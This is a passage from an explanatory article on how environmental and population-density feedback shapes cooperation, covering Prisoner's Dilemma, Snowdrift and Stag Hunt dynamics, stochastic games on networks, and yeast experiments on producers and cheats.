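| Prisoner's Dilemma | Everyone defects | Stable mixture at 1/2 |
| Snowdrift | Stable mixture at 2/3 | Everyone defects from below 1/2, stable mixture at 2/3 from above it |
| Stag Hunt | Threshold at 2/3 | Stable mixture at 1/2 from below 2/3, everyone cooperates from above it |

Two of the three games now have both a threshold and a stable mixture, although only two players meet at a time. Chen and colleagues describe the mixture in the Prisoner's Dilemma as robust because it doesn't depend on the starting share or the exact payoffs. But the mixture is at one half only because they assume the advantage reverses when the environment is exactly half depleted. They chose a full reversal to avoid adding parameters, and a real resource need not behave this way.

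Feedback can also act separately on each pair of players. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each pair of neighbours on a network plays one of two games, and the number of cooperators in the pair affects which game they play next. Under weak selection, these changes helped cooperation when payoffs were additive, as in the simplest Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in Snowdrift or in a game where two players share the benefits of their contributions. Rewarding mutual cooperation with a better game therefore does not always promote cooperation.

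Switching between games at random, regardless of what the players do, can still help cooperation in some networks. If everyone is connected only to a single hub and plays a game with additive payoffs, weak selection doesn't favour cooperators, however large the benefit of cooperation. It can favour them if players sometimes play Snowdrift instead.

### A threshold and a mixture in yeast

In the 2009 yeast experiments, sugar producers and non-producers coexisted, and each round of growth started at the same density. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, let density vary. They followed 60 cultures with different starting points for five days. Every day they moved a small sample of each culture into fresh sucrose, diluting it 667-fold, and measured the number of cells and the share of producers.

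At high density, free sugar is plentiful, so non-producers grow faster and the share of producers falls. With fewer producers there is less sugar, and the population shrinks. At low density, producers grow faster because they keep a little of the sugar they make, and their share rises until the population can grow again. On a plot of density against the share of producers, the cultures spiralled towards a stable mixture with about 9 per cent producers. A second set of 60 cultures, which started near that point and ran for eight days, also spiralled.

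Cultures that started with too few cells died out. The experiment therefore shows a threshold and a stable mixture in one system, but the threshold differs from that of a Stag Hunt. It depends on both density and the share of producers, so one culture can survive while another with the same share dies out. Below the threshold, producers increase their share even as the population dies, whereas in a Stag Hunt cooperators below the threshold lose share to defectors. Cultures of producers alone also need a minimum density to survive, so the threshold exists even without cheating.

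Density also affects cheating that involves no shared sugar. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, studied a yeast that forms fast-sinking clusters and a single-celled strain that sinks quickly only by attaching to them. Each day the researchers kept only the cells that had sunk to the bottom. Over 15 days, the single cells declined faster in diluted cultures, where they met fewer clusters. From curves fitted to this decline, the researchers project that some single cells would persist, in numbers that depend on density. This is weaker evidence for a stable mixture than the spirals of Sanchez and Gore. The researchers also controlled the density, so the cheats could not change it.

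In the 2013 experiment, the population was only about 3 per cent smaller at the mixture of producers and cheats than with producers alone. But it contained only about one twelfth as many producers, which left it much closer to the threshold. When Sanchez and Gore diluted cultures by a factor of 32,000 for one day, all six cultures of pure producers recovered and all six mixed cultures died out.

Survival also depended on how quickly the dilution increased. After a sudden and lasting increase in the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, only one of six mixed cultures survived. When the same increase came in two steps, with ten days at 1,333-fold in between, all six survived.
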